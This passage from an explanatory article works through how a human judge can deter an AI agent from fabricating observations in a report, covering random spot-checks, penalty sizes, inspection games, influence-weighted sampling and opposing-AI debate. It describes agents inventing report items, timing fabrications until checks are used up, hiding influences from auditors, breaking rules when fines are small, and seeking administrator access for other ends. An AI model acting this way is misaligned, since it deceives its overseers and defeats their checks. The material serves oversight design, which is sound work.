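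"95% confidence" means that a report with a false share of 14% or more would have failed the check at least 95% of the time. It doesn't give the probability that the agent was honest, which also depends on how common dishonest agents are. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 50 report everything truthfully and 50 include one false item each. All 50 honest reports pass, and so do about 45 of the dishonest ones. The chance that a report contains a false item is therefore 50% before the check and still 47% after it passes. If the dishonest agents had each made up ten items, only about 17 of their reports would pass, and the chance after passing would fall to about 25%.

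The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of AI agents, and in late 2025 it warned that spot-checking transcripts might not catch "infrequent behavior like cheating". If an agent cheated in one run out of a thousand, someone who read 50 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 5% chance of reading one in which it cheated.

CAISI had AI models help read the transcripts so that reviewers could cover far more of them. While developing the system, it deliberately started with models that flagged too much, then had people review the flags and refine the instructions. It also combines the verdicts of several models, because any one model sometimes makes mistakes. This works for CAISI because it already has the transcripts. The judge in the payment case could also have an AI model do the comparing, but someone would still have to fetch the record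 behind each of the 200 items.

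## How large the penalty must be

Twenty random checks of the payment-server report have a 10% chance of including any fabricated item. The judge can compensate for such low odds by setting a penalty large enough that the agent gains nothing on average by fabricating.

Suppose the agent gains G if its fabrication goes undetected and loses R if the judge detects it, where an honest report counts as zero. A *risk-neutral* agent cares only about its average result, so a 10% chance of losing 9 is as bad for it as a certain loss of 0.9. If the detection probability is P, a fabrication is worth on average

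(1 − P)G − PR.

Honesty is at least as good when this is zero or less, which means

R/G ≥ (1 − P)/P.

If the judge catches half of all fabrications (P = 0.50), the penalty only has to match the gain. It must be at least 9 times the gain at P = 0.10, 19 times at P = 0.05, and 99 times at P = 0.01. If the judge can't check an item at all, P is zero and no penalty is large enough.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets up the same comparison for an AI system that proposes actions to an auditor, and also counts the cost of preparing each report. That cost matters because inventing an observation is usually less work than making one. The agent saves the effort even if the judge catches it later, so at P = 0.10 the penalty must cover 9 times the gain plus 10 times the effort saved. (The inequality printed in the paper has the two costs the wrong way round, but its payoffs give this result.)

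The multiple is also 10 for any other benefit the agent keeps after the judge catches it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, assume that a model benefits from a persuasive wrong answer whether or not an auditor flags it. The model's reward for passing an audit must then exceed its reward for failing one by at least the benefit divided by P. If the judge can take back the benefit, the additional penalty can be slightly smaller.

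Hidden repeat draws raise the required penalty much more. In the example from Karamuk and colleagues with ten bad items among 1,000, a penalty of about half the gain is enough for a single draw, but five hidden draws require a penalty of more than seven times the gain.

### One fabrication or several

The agent also chooses how many items to fabricate. Suppose each false item earns it g if the report passes, but a single detected fabrication costs it all of these gains and a penalty R as well. With k false items, honesty is at least as good when R ≥ kg(1 − P)/P. For a long report of which the judge checks 10%, this gives:

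| False items (k) | Detection probability (P) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.0g |
| 2 | 0.19 | 8.5g |
| 5 | 0.41 | 7.2g |
| 10 | 0.65 | 5.4g |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.3g |

The payment-server report has only 200 items, which lowers these figures slightly, to 7.1g for five fabrications. The penalty needed falls as the number of fabrications, k, rises, because the odds of escaping detection fall faster than the total gain grows. A penalty of 9g therefore deters any number of fabrications, and the judge doesn't have to guess k.

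A smaller penalty R still reduces the number of fabrications. Each further fabrication earns the agent another g but cuts its chance of escape by a tenth, so the agent benefits from adding one only while the number it has already made, plus R/g, is below 9. An agent that faces no penalty beyond losing its gains stops at nine fabrications, and one that faces a penalty of 6g stops at three. Each additional g of penalty removes one more. A single fabrication is the hardest to deter because random checks are least likely to catch it.

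In the payment-server case, the agent may not gain from each false item separately, because the company either switches the server off or keeps it. If item 14 alone decides the outcome, the agent needs one fabrication and the penalty must be 9G. If the company would change its mind only after several false items, the agent fabricates exactly that many, since fewer would gain it nothing and more would only add risk. With 20 checks of 200 items, the required penalty is 4.3G if the agent needs two false items, 1.4G if it needs five, and 0.5G if it needs ten.

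If hiding the fallback takes four false items instead of one, the penalty needed drops from 9G to 1.9G with no extra checks. This gives the judge another reason to ask for related records.

### When the agent can see the checks being used

So far, the judge has drawn its sample after the agent finished the report. But some observations can be checked only as they happen. Suppose the agent takes one reading of the old server's live traffic every day for ten days, and the judge has time to take its own reading on only one of those days. After each reading, the agent finds out whether the judge was watching. Once the judge has used its only check, the agent can invent the remaining readings without being caught.

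This is an *inspection game*, a kind of model that researchers have applied to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a version in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods, and the game ends if it catches a violation. Write T for the number of periods left, n for the number of checks left, and ρ for the ratio R/G. If the agent wants to fabricate once, and both sides play as well as they can, the agent's expected gain is

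G × C(T − 1, n) / s(T, n),

where s(T, n) is the sum of C(T, i) × ρ^(n − i) for i from 0 to n. The judge should check in the current period with probability s(T − 1, n − 1) / s(T, n), and recalculate this after each period.

With ten days and one check, s(10, 1) is 10 + ρ. A penalty of nine times the gain (ρ = 9) would be just enough to deter a single fabrication if the agent couldn't see the check. At that penalty, the judge uses its check on each of the first nine days with probability 1/19 and keeps it for the last day with probability 10/19. The agent still expects to gain 9/19 of G, or about 0.47G.

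The agent can get an expected gain of 9G/19 in two ways. It can fabricate on the first day, gaining G with probability 18/19 and losing 9G otherwise. Or it can wait until the judge has used the check and then fabricate safely. The judge uses the check before day ten, the last day, with probability 9/19. If the judge hasn't used it by then, the agent stays honest because it knows the judge will check that day. As long as the agent can wait like this, no penalty brings its expected gain to zero. A larger penalty only lets the judge hold the check back for longer. A second check, however, reduces the agent's expected gain to 0.17G.

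Von Stengel shows that the judge's best schedule is the same however many readings the agent would like to invent, provided that the penalty for each violation is in fixed proportion to its reward. The agent's gain does depend on that number. If it could profit by G from a false reading on every day, it would expect to gain about 2.4G in total.

The judge does better if it can commit to its random schedule. Without a commitment, a judge that expected an honest reading today would save its check for later, so the agent could safely fabricate today's reading. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably, and the agent sometimes fabricates even while the judge still has its check.

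The judge can commit by announcing its checking probabilities, which are the same as before, and letting a random device it can't override decide each morning whether to check. At those probabilities the agent gains equally from honesty and fabrication, but the judge could make honesty strictly better by checking slightly more often. In von Stengel's solution the agent therefore stays honest as long as a check remains. It fabricates once the judge has used its last check, because nothing deters it any longer.

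The table shows the effect for ten days and one check. We count each missed fabrication as a loss of 1 for the judge, and assume that each caught one is a loss of 0.5.

| Penalty ÷ gain | Chance of a check on each of days 1–9 | Chance of a check on day 10 | Judge's loss without commitment | Judge's loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 5.3% | 53% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
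| 90 | 1% | 91% | 0.95 | 0.09 |

Without commitment, a heavier penalty doesn't help the judge. Agarwal and colleagues find the same in a one-round model where a *solver* answers questions and an *auditor* decides whether to check the answers. When neither can gain by changing its behaviour, the share of honest answers depends only on the auditor's own rewards and costs. Increasing the solver's penalty just makes the auditor check less often, because checking a mostly honest solver wastes effort.

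A judge may not want to rely on an agent choosing honesty when it expects to do equally well by fabricating. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also lets the judge announce its policy first, but assumes that the agents then settle on the response that is worst for the judge. The judge can guard against this by checking slightly more often than the break-even rate, so that the agent does better by being honest.

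The judge can also keep the agent from benefiting by waiting if it hides whether it has used its check. The agent then again faces a 10% risk on any day it chooses, and a penalty of nine times the gain is enough. If the judge can't hide its checks, it can check each day with an independent 10% probability, so the agent can't use past checks to predict future ones. The drawback is that the judge's workload becomes unpredictable. Over ten days, it makes no checks 35% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Von Stengel suggests agreeing on an overall frequency like this as an alternative to a fixed number of inspections.

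### What an AI agent can lose

These calculations hold only if the penalty affects the agent's behaviour. A contractor who lies can lose money or a licence, but an AI agent usually has neither.

One option is for the developer to give a low score in training to any run whose report fails a re-check. The training algorithm then makes similar runs less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense, which doesn't require the model to know or reason about the penalty. But the developer must be able to train the agent on tasks with re-checks, and the honesty it learns there has to carry over to jobs like the payment server.

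The gain from fabricating can also come from training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked language models about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. One *reward model*, a model that scores answers during training, scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest admissions of uncertainty. Models trained with it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Under the deterrence condition, a developer that caught one invention in ten would need a penalty of roughly four to seven standard deviations to cancel such a gain.

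The judge can instead reject the whole report. This penalty assumes that the agent's behaviour depends on acceptance, perhaps because its training rewarded accepted reports. The agent can't lose more this way than an honest report would have earned. If an honest report is worth H and a false item adds G, then at P = 0.10 rejection deters fabrication only if H is at least 9G. An agent that has found almost nothing in a week, and expects the company to reject an honest report, has very little to lose by making something up.

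A third penalty is to stop using the agent. This can deter the agent only if it has aims beyond its current task. Otherwise, it loses nothing if the company switches to a competitor next month, although the firm that built it loses business. The penalty may therefore work mostly through developers and contractors, who can respond by training or supervising their agents better.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a company that checks everyone at the same rate, and shows that those who lose least when caught are the last to be deterred. Rearranging the condition shows that the judge needs a detection probability of P ≥ G/(G + R). A contractor with 20G of future business at stake stays honest at P = 0.05. One that is about to close, with only 2G to lose, requires P = 0.33, or 67 checks out of 200 if it fabricates a single item. Checking enough to deter everyone makes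 sense only if checks cost almost nothing, so some remaining cheating doesn't prove the checks have failed.

### Telling a model about the penalty

The judge could also describe the checks and the penalty in the agent's instructions. This assumes that the agent will weigh them roughly according to the formula, but experiments suggest that many models don't.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A verifier could test only some of these claims. Under one rule, it mainly tested the parts that the model called important, so a model could avoid testing by claiming that nothing had mattered. Under another, the choice of tests didn't depend on the report. The models picked from a list of possible reports. When the list showed each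 report's expected payoff, they nearly always hid the influences under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they adapted to it much less.

Stating a weak penalty can do harm. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant told to keep costs down. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied.

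Okamoto and colleagues then added to the instructions that random audits took place, that being flagged was unlikely, and that the fine was $2,400. Seven of the models complied less often. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%, while five models still complied every time. When the instructions described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

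The models that broke the rule were following the arithmetic. The company keeps its $2,400 saving even if it has to pay the fine, so a $2,400 fine deters only if an audit is certain, while a $7,200 fine deters if the chance of an audit is at least one in three. But the same models had obeyed the rule when they had no fine to calculate with. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's 2000 study of daycare centres, in which parents treated a new fine for late pickup as a price and came late more often.

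Evidence of enforcement, by contrast, raised compliance. In a version that stated the regulation as a fact rather than a command, with the same small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. When it also read that a similar company had been fined, it complied 92% of the time. These experiments tested whether agents would break a purchasing rule, and those that did mostly broke it openly. An agent that fabricates observations might respond differently. Still, a judge that can't impose a large penalty may do better to require accurate reports without stating the size of the penalty.

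### Rare checks with heavy penalties

If a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection, the judge could save a lot of work by checking very little. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in a 1968 paper on crime. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, he treated an offence as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment. Checks take time, while raising a penalty takes almost no effort. If the judge of the payment-server report cut its checks from 20 to one, the chance of catching a single fabrication would fall to 0.5%, but raising the penalty from 9 to 199 times the gain would deter a risk-neutral agent just as well.

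Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, reach a similar result under a stricter standard. They want honesty to be the best choice even for participants who can't reason through every way events might unfold. If every participant can be checked, high enough fines achieve this with a small number of checks that doesn't grow with the number of participants. But they doubt that anyone could enforce fines that large. They also show that if some participants can't be checked at all, some problems require a number of checks that grows in proportion to the number of participants.

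Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters using a flawed reward model. They audited a random share of its answers with better reward models. An audited answer received the better models' score, minus a fine if the flawed model's score had been too high. They compared three combinations with the same average fine: auditing 2% of answers with a fine rate of 50, 5% with a rate of 20, and 20% with a rate of 5. By Becker's argument, all three should work equally well.

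Other models compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. Without audits, they preferred the new answers 66.6% of the time. The rare, severe audits raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 5% of answers raised it to about 71% and auditing 20% to 71.4%. Auditing 5% of answers without fines raised it to 68.0%, so most of the improvement at that rate seems to have come from the fines rather than the better scores.

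Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how training works. The algorithm updates the model from small batches of answers, and the rare penalties are so large that a few answers dominate the update. A model in training learns only from penalties it receives, whereas a person can respond to the threat of one. If the judge catches one fabrication in 200, training will on average reward 199 of them before it punishes one.

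This experiment used a small model and measured the general quality of its answers, not whether it invented observations. Rare audits also halved the share of the model's reward gains that the better reward models didn't support. But the results favour frequent, mild penalties for a developer who wants to train honest reporting. Heavy penalties also do more damage whenever a faulty re-check punishes an honest agent.

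Even if severity deterred as well as certainty, the judge could raise the penalty only to R_max, the most an agent can lose. Beyond that, only a higher chance of detection, P, deters more. At P = 0.10, the maximum penalty deters only fabrications that gain the agent less than a ninth of R_max. That limit rises to R_max at P = 0.50 and to 19 times R_max at P = 0.95.

A single false report might be worth more to the agent than anything the judge can take away later. Suppose the company lets the agent do the switch-off itself, which requires administrator access to the payment system. An agent that wanted this access for some other purpose could accept a low training score or the loss of future work to get it. A penalty after the agent has used the access would not undo the harm, so the judge would have to check the items that access depends on before granting it.

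## Choosing which items to check

Uniform sampling gives each of the 200 items in the payment-server report the same 10% chance of a re-check. Item 14 could by itself determine whether the company switches the server off, but it is no more likely to be checked than an item about one quiet hour of traffic. If the judge could verify any item but has time for only 20, it may do better by giving some items a higher chance than others. It could favour the items that matter most to its decision, use the agent's report to choose, or ask an opposing AI system to name an item.

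### Checking important items more often

Write G_i for what the agent gains if it fabricates item i and gets away with it. By the deterrence condition, fabricating that item alone doesn't pay if the judge checks it with probability at least

G_i / (G_i + R).

Suppose a report has eleven items and the penalty is R = 9. One item is worth 9 to the agent and the other ten are worth 1 each. The judge needs to check the item worth 9 with probability 9/18, or 0.5, and each of the others with probability 1/10, for an average of 1.5 checks per report. If the judge checked every item with the same probability, that probability would have to be 0.5, for an average of 5.5 checks.

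The same probabilities also deter the agent from fabricating several items at once, as long as the gains simply add up and the judge decides about each item independently. Item i escapes with probability R/(G_i + R), which is 1 divided by (1 + G_i/R). The chance that a whole set of fabrications escapes is therefore 1 divided by the product of these terms. To deter the set, that chance must be no more than 1 divided by (1 + ΣG_i/R), where ΣG_i is the total gain. So the judge needs

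1 + ΣG_i/R ≤ Π(1 + G_i/R).

This always holds, because multiplying out the right-hand side gives everything on the left plus extra terms that can't be negative. In the example, an agent that fabricated all eleven items would gain 19 if it went undetected. But that would happen only 17% of the time, and on average the agent would lose about 4.

Deciding independently whether to check each item makes the workload uneven and would leave 17% of reports with no checks. A judge that prefers a steadier number of checks can coordinate these decisions, but it should avoid drawing the same items together. If two items always appear in the same sample, fabricating both is no riskier than fabricating one.

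The gain from falsifying two items is not always the sum of the gains from falsifying each one alone. Suppose the company would keep the old server if it learned of either the fallback in the configuration file or the firewall rule that goes with it. Falsifying only one gains the agent nothing, because the other still reveals the dependency. A judge that weighed each item separately would check neither, and the agent could safely falsify both. The judge therefore has to treat the pair as a single item. If falsifying both is worth 9, checking one of the two half the time is enough, and either one will do, because the agent gains only if it falsifies both.

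The judge can estimate an item's influence by asking how its own decision would change if the item were false. As the example shows, errors in this estimate are harmful in only one direction.

| How the judge sets the probabilities | Average checks | Agent's best average gain from one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| By influence, judged correctly | 1.5 | 0 |
| By influence, with one small item mistaken for a big one | 1.9 | 0 |
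| By influence, with the big item mistaken for a small one | 1.1 | 7.2 |
| Equally, with the same effort as the first row | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Equally, with enough effort to deter everything | 5.5 | 0 |

Underrating the big item is the worse mistake, because it leaves the agent with most of its gain, whereas overrating a small one only wastes a little work. A judge that doubts its estimates can set a minimum checking rate. Checking every small item a quarter of the time raises the total to three checks and deters any fabrication worth up to 3.

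The agent may well know better than the judge which items are decisive, but the judge can't rely on the agent to identify them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the verifier mainly tested the influences that a model called important, and models that could see the payoffs nearly always hid those influences.

### Letting the report set the odds

Despite that failure, the agent can still have a say in what the judge checks. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, describe a scheme in which the agent chooses the odds of each item being checked and still can't gain by lying. In their example, a firm wants to know how good a job candidate is at mathematics and at coding. The candidate knows both skill levels, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and wants the firm to believe their total is as high as possible. The firm has time for only one test, which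 measures one of the two skills exactly.

If the firm picks the test in advance, it learns only one of the candidate's two skills. It does better by letting the candidate pick, because a candidate who asks for the mathematics test is presumably worse at coding. But it can learn both skills exactly by asking the candidate for p = x/(x + y), where x is the candidate's skill at mathematics and y is their skill at coding. The firm then gives the mathematics test with probability p and the coding test otherwise, and calculates the untested skill from the test score and p.

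Suppose x = 0.6 for mathematics and y = 0.2 for coding. An honest candidate asks for the mathematics test with probability 0.75. If the firm gives that test, it measures 0.6 and infers that coding is a third of that, or 0.2. If it gives the coding test, it measures 0.2 and infers 0.6 for mathematics. Either way, it concludes that the total is 0.8.

A candidate who wants to look stronger might ask for even odds, which amounts to claiming that both skills are equal. Half the time the firm measures 0.6 in mathematics and believes the total is 1.2. The other half it measures 0.2 in coding and believes the total is 0.4. The average is still 0.8. In general, a candidate who asks for probability q makes an average impression of

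q × (x/q) + (1 − q) × (y/(1 − q)) = x + y.

A claim that makes the candidate look better after one test also makes that test less likely, and the two effects cancel. Asking for the mathematics test with certainty is worse for the candidate, because the firm then infers that they have no coding skill and believes their total is 0.6. So no request raises the firm's average estimate of the total above 0.8.

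Many of these requests do equally well, so the candidate has no positive reason to be honest. A risk-averse candidate does have one, because honesty gives 0.8 for certain, while lying gives a gamble with the same average. Carroll and Egorov prove that any scheme of this kind that reveals everything still works when the candidate is risk-averse.

In another version of the scheme, the candidate reports both skills, and the firm tests each with a probability equal to its share of the reported total. If the test contradicts the report, the firm treats the candidate as having no skill at all. This works for the same reason as influence weighting. A candidate with 0.6 in mathematics and nothing in coding who claims 0.2 in coding would gain 0.2 if believed and lose 0.6 if caught. By the deterrence formula, the firm must test coding with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. To deter a candidate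 who has only the 0.2 in coding and invents the 0.6, it must test mathematics with probability 0.75, and because the two probabilities add up to 1, a single test is enough.

In this version, even a small mismatch makes the candidate lose all credit for what was true, which is harsh on an honest candidate who is slightly wrong about his own skill. The version in which the candidate names the odds is more forgiving, because a small error in the odds only slightly changes what the firm infers.

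### When every item has to hold

Everything so far depends on the candidate's payoff being the sum of the two skills. Carroll and Egorov also work out which other payoffs let the firm learn everything from one test. Write V(x, y) for what the candidate gets if the firm believes his skills are x and y, with V(0, 0) = 0. To stop someone who has only the first skill from claiming both, the firm must test the second with probability at least

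1 − V(x, 0)/V(x, y).

The same reasoning for someone who has only the second skill gives a minimum for the first test. The firm can meet both minimums with one test only if they add up to no more than 1, which means

V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

In other words, having both skills must not be worth more than the two are worth separately.

The general theorem covers any number of dimensions. A payoff is *submodular* if improving one skill adds no more when the other skills are high than when they are low. The skills are then substitutes, and the firm can always learn all of them with one random test. A payoff is *strictly supermodular* if improving one skill adds more when the others are high. The skills then reinforce each other, and no scheme with one test reveals them all.

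If the firm pays only for the candidate's better skill, the payoff is submodular, and the firm can test whichever skill the candidate rates higher. If it pays only for the weaker skill, one test is not enough. Someone who is strong only in mathematics gains the entire payoff by claiming to be strong in both, and loses nothing if caught, since the honest report would have earned nothing. To deter that claim, the firm would have to test coding every time, and to deter the same claim from people who are strong only in coding, it would also have to test mathematics every time.

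Whether the payment-server report resembles the first case or the second depends on what the agent recommends. If the agent says that something still uses the old server, one genuine dependency is enough to justify keeping it, so the judge can check only the strongest piece of evidence. If the agent says that nothing uses the server, every observation has to be true, because a single overlooked job would make payments fail. This is the supermodular case, and safety claims often have this form.

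Suppose all 200 items are equally necessary, one of them is false, and the worst the judge can do is reject the report. The agent loses nothing by lying, because an honest report would also have led the company to keep the server. The judge would have to check all 200 items to deter it. Carroll and Egorov allow no punishment beyond a bad impression, but with a penalty from outside the decision, fewer checks are enough. If that penalty, R, is nine times the gain from lying, each item needs a 10% chance of being checked, or 20 checks in total. Weighting by influence gives uniform sampling here because every item is equally decisive.

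### Yes-or-no decisions

The scheme with the job candidate is also weaker when the firm has only two choices, like the company in the payment case. Suppose the firm hires anyone whose total seems to be at least 1. The candidate with skills of 0.6 and 0.2 has a total of 0.8, so he shouldn't get the job. But if he asks the firm to give the mathematics test with probability 0.6, then 60% of the time it will give that test, measure 0.6, infer 0.4 for coding, and hire him.

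Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check one fact before accepting or rejecting a request, and who cannot punish a lie. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if she did well in both of her last two jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. Whatever rule the employer uses, the chances of deciding wrongly add up to at least 1 across three possible workers: one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second.

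To see why, consider any message the best worker would send. Rejecting her would be a mistake. If the employer hires her after calling her first employer, someone who did well only in the first job could have sent the same message and been hired. If he calls her second employer instead, someone who did well only in the second job could have done the same. Choosing at random which one to call spreads the errors, so that the employer always hires the good worker and hires each of the others half the time.

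A single check is still useful. Glazer and Rubinstein show that with two facts and one check, the best rule leads to the wrong decision at most a third of the time. The listener can reject every request if few deserve acceptance. If many do, he can check one of the two claims at random and accept the request unless that claim turns out to be false.

Random checks aren't always best. Suppose there are two facts, each with a value between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the listener should accept if the two values add up to at least 1. Randomly checking the speaker's claims leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Asking the speaker to prove that one of the values is at least 2/3 reduces the error rate to a sixth. But if the listener should accept only when at least two of three facts are good, the best rule uses a random check. The speaker names two good facts, and the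 listener checks one of them at random. When every combination of good and bad facts is equally likely, this rule leads to the wrong decision 19% of the time, compared with 25% for the best rule without chance.

In a later model by Glazer and Rubinstein, the speaker decides which fact to reveal, and the listener can in theory do equally well. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested this with 192 participants. Senders received two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and reported them to a receiver. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted, while receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. The receiver chose which card to see in half the sessions, and the sender chose in the other half.

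Senders with bad hands lied more than 80% of the time, most often by overstating the lower card and reporting the higher one correctly if it was at least 7. When they controlled the check, they revealed the higher card 96% of the time. Receivers who controlled the check picked the higher claim 65% of the time. Receivers made the right decision in 78.2% of rounds when they chose the card to check and 76.7% when senders chose, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

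Burdea and colleagues calculated how well receivers could have done against the senders they faced. Checking at random and accepting any hand claimed to be good if the checked card matched the claim would have been right 79.2% of the time. Always checking the higher claim, and accepting only if it was true and at least 7, would have raised this to 84.8%. Checking the higher claim worked better because that claim was more often false, and a false claim usually meant a bad hand.

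For a judge that relies on penalties, though, it matters a lot who chooses the item to check. When the sender had claimed a good hand, cards chosen by the receiver turned out to be misreported in about 30% of cases. For cards chosen by the sender, the figure was under 4%, because people seldom volunteer a card they have lied about. Letting the sender choose did little harm in that game, which had no penalty for lying, but if the payment-server judge let the agent choose, it would find almost no false reports to penalise.

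### How far the agent's advice can help

An agent might still influence the check without choosing it. In *Checking Cheap Talk* (2025, revised 2026), Ball and Gao analyse a seller who always wants to make a sale and a buyer who can inspect one feature of the product before deciding. Each feature is either good or bad. The seller can claim anything without penalty, so without an inspection the message couldn't affect the sale.

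A seller can increase sales by pointing out a product's best features if the buyer can inspect one before deciding. The seller names the k best features without revealing how good they are, and the buyer inspects one of them at random and buys if it is good. Suppose the product has four features, is equally likely to have any number of good ones from zero to four, and is worth 1 to the buyer for each good feature. At a price of 1.5, a buyer who inspects a random feature buys half the time. If the seller instead points to the single best feature, the buyer buys 80% of the time. The buyer's average gain also rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80, because a failed inspection now means the product has no good features.

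The buyer never does worse on average than with a random inspection, because he can always ignore the advice. The advice helps the seller only up to a price of about 2.3. Above that, one of the seller's favourite features is not enough to reassure the buyer, so no message improves the seller's chances. Ball and Gao find similar patterns when the buyer can inspect several features.

Inspecting a single item has a proven limit when a decision requires every item to be good. A product with one bad feature out of N sells with at least (N − 1)/N times the probability of a perfect one, averaged over which feature is bad. This is because the seller can send the same message they would send for a perfect product, and the single inspection will usually miss the flaw. With 200 features, the flawed product sells at least 99.5% as often as the perfect one.

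The same argument with 20 inspections gives 90%. So if all 200 observations in the payment-server report are equally necessary, a judge that re-checks 20 of them and never rejects an honest report can catch a single fabrication at most 10% of the time on average. Exchanging messages with the agent before the re-checks cannot raise that limit, and uniform sampling already reaches it. To do better, the judge needs information from a source other than the agent.

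### Letting an opponent name the item

An opposing AI system could tell the judge which item to check. If the opponent has read the same records, it knows that item 14 is false and can tell the judge to open the configuration file. One re-check is then certain to catch the fabrication, however long the report is, so even a small penalty is enough to deter it. In most cases the judge might not need to check anything, because the agent expects the opponent to expose a false item.

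Irving and colleagues make this argument about their picture game, in which two people debate whether a picture shows a cat or a dog and each can reveal only one pixel. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob doesn't spend his pixel to prove her wrong, he in effect admits that she is right. If Bob is lying, he may accept the colour but claim that the cat's green eye is a blade of grass. Alice can then point out that grass would also show above or below the spot, and the debate narrows until they disagree about something that one pixel can settle.

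The same approach works for claims that summarise too much evidence to list. Suppose the agent reports how many payments in a log of a million lines went through the old server, and the opponent says the number is wrong. The agent has to give a separate number for each half of the log. The judge confirms that the two numbers add up to the total, and the opponent says which one is wrong. The agent then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about one line, and the judge reads it. If the total was false, at least one of the two numbers must be false at every step, so the agent can't avoid detection by choosing how to split the total.

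The agent has to commit to each answer before the opponent chooses where to look. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the dishonest program normally had to name a false digit at the start. Without that requirement, the judge's accuracy with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%.

The opponent also needs a reason to point out false items. Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both systems for appearing honest, instead of letting only one win, would let them agree on a consistent false story. A contest also discourages baseless accusations, because an opponent that names a true item uses up the judge's check and loses. The two systems must be about equally capable, or the stronger one may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Running two copies of the same model is an easy way to match them, but both might misread a file in the same way and never disagree about it.

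The hardest condition to meet is that the opponent must have seen what the agent saw. An opponent that has never opened the configuration file can only guess which of the 200 items is false, and it will be right 0.5% of the time, no more often than a single random check. Its failure to object to an item also doesn't show that the item is true, because it would not object to an invented item that sounded plausible.

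As long as the records exist, the company can have the opponent read them. This repeats much of the agent's work, but it uses machine time instead of the judge's time. The judge then needs to verify only the opponent's accusation.

Suppose the opponent has time to read only 100 of the 200 records, chosen at random, and reports any false item it finds. If it finds none, the judge should spend its 20 checks on the other 100. The opponent has a 50% chance of catching a single fabrication, and the judge has a 20% chance of catching it if the opponent misses it, so the overall chance of detection is 60%. A penalty of two-thirds of the gain is then enough, whereas 20 random checks alone would require a penalty of nine times the gain.

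This works only if the agent can't tell which records the opponent will read. If it can, it will put its fabrication among the other 100, where the chance of detection is 20% and the penalty must be four times the gain to deter it.

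## When the re-check itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that a re-check always shows whether an observation is true, but it can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a re-check that marks a true observation as false, which hurts honest agents. A *missed fabrication* is a re-check that passes a fabricated observation as true, which helps dishonest ones.

### Why re-checks fail

A re-check can be wrong because the world has changed since the agent looked, as when an engineer edits a configuration file before the judge opens it. This can be common with web pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by AI research tools. Of the 4,121 addresses cited by OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% did not work. About two-thirds of these had copies in the Wayback Machine, an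 archive of old web pages, so the pages had once existed, but a judge who only tried the links might have taken them for inventions. The rest, 3.5% of all the addresses, were missing from the archive.

Even a missing archive copy doesn't prove that the agent made up an address, because the archive doesn't cover the whole web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same test and calls such addresses only likely fabrications. Some working pages also look dead to a simple program because their sites block bots. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclear addresses in an automated browser, 89% either worked or were blocked.

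Some tools give different results on the same input. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test that sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, even though the model always picked the most likely next word. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the server is, caused the variation. If an item in the payment-server report is a language model's summary of old emails, the judge could run the same tool on the same emails and get a different summary.

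The judge can also misread the evidence. If the agent reports that a backup job finished at two in the morning, and the judge overlooks that the log uses another time zone, a true item looks false. A careless judge can miss a fabrication too. When re-checking item 14, the judge might see the new server's name in the configuration file and stop reading before the line that lists the old one as a fallback.

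### Adding the error rates to the formula

Let α be the chance that a re-check of a true item gives a false alarm, and m the chance that a re-check of a fabricated item misses the fabrication. Suppose the judge's n checks include j of the k fabricated items. The judge sees no mismatch only if all j of these pass, which has probability m^j, and all the true items pass too, which has probability (1 − α)^(n − j). Averaging over the possible values of j gives

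chance of at least one mismatch = 1 − Σ h(j) × m^j × (1 − α)^(n − j),

where h(j) = C(k, j) × C(N − k, n − j) / C(N, n) is the chance that the sample contains exactly j fabricated items. If both error rates are zero, only the term for j = 0 remains, and this is the error-free formula again.

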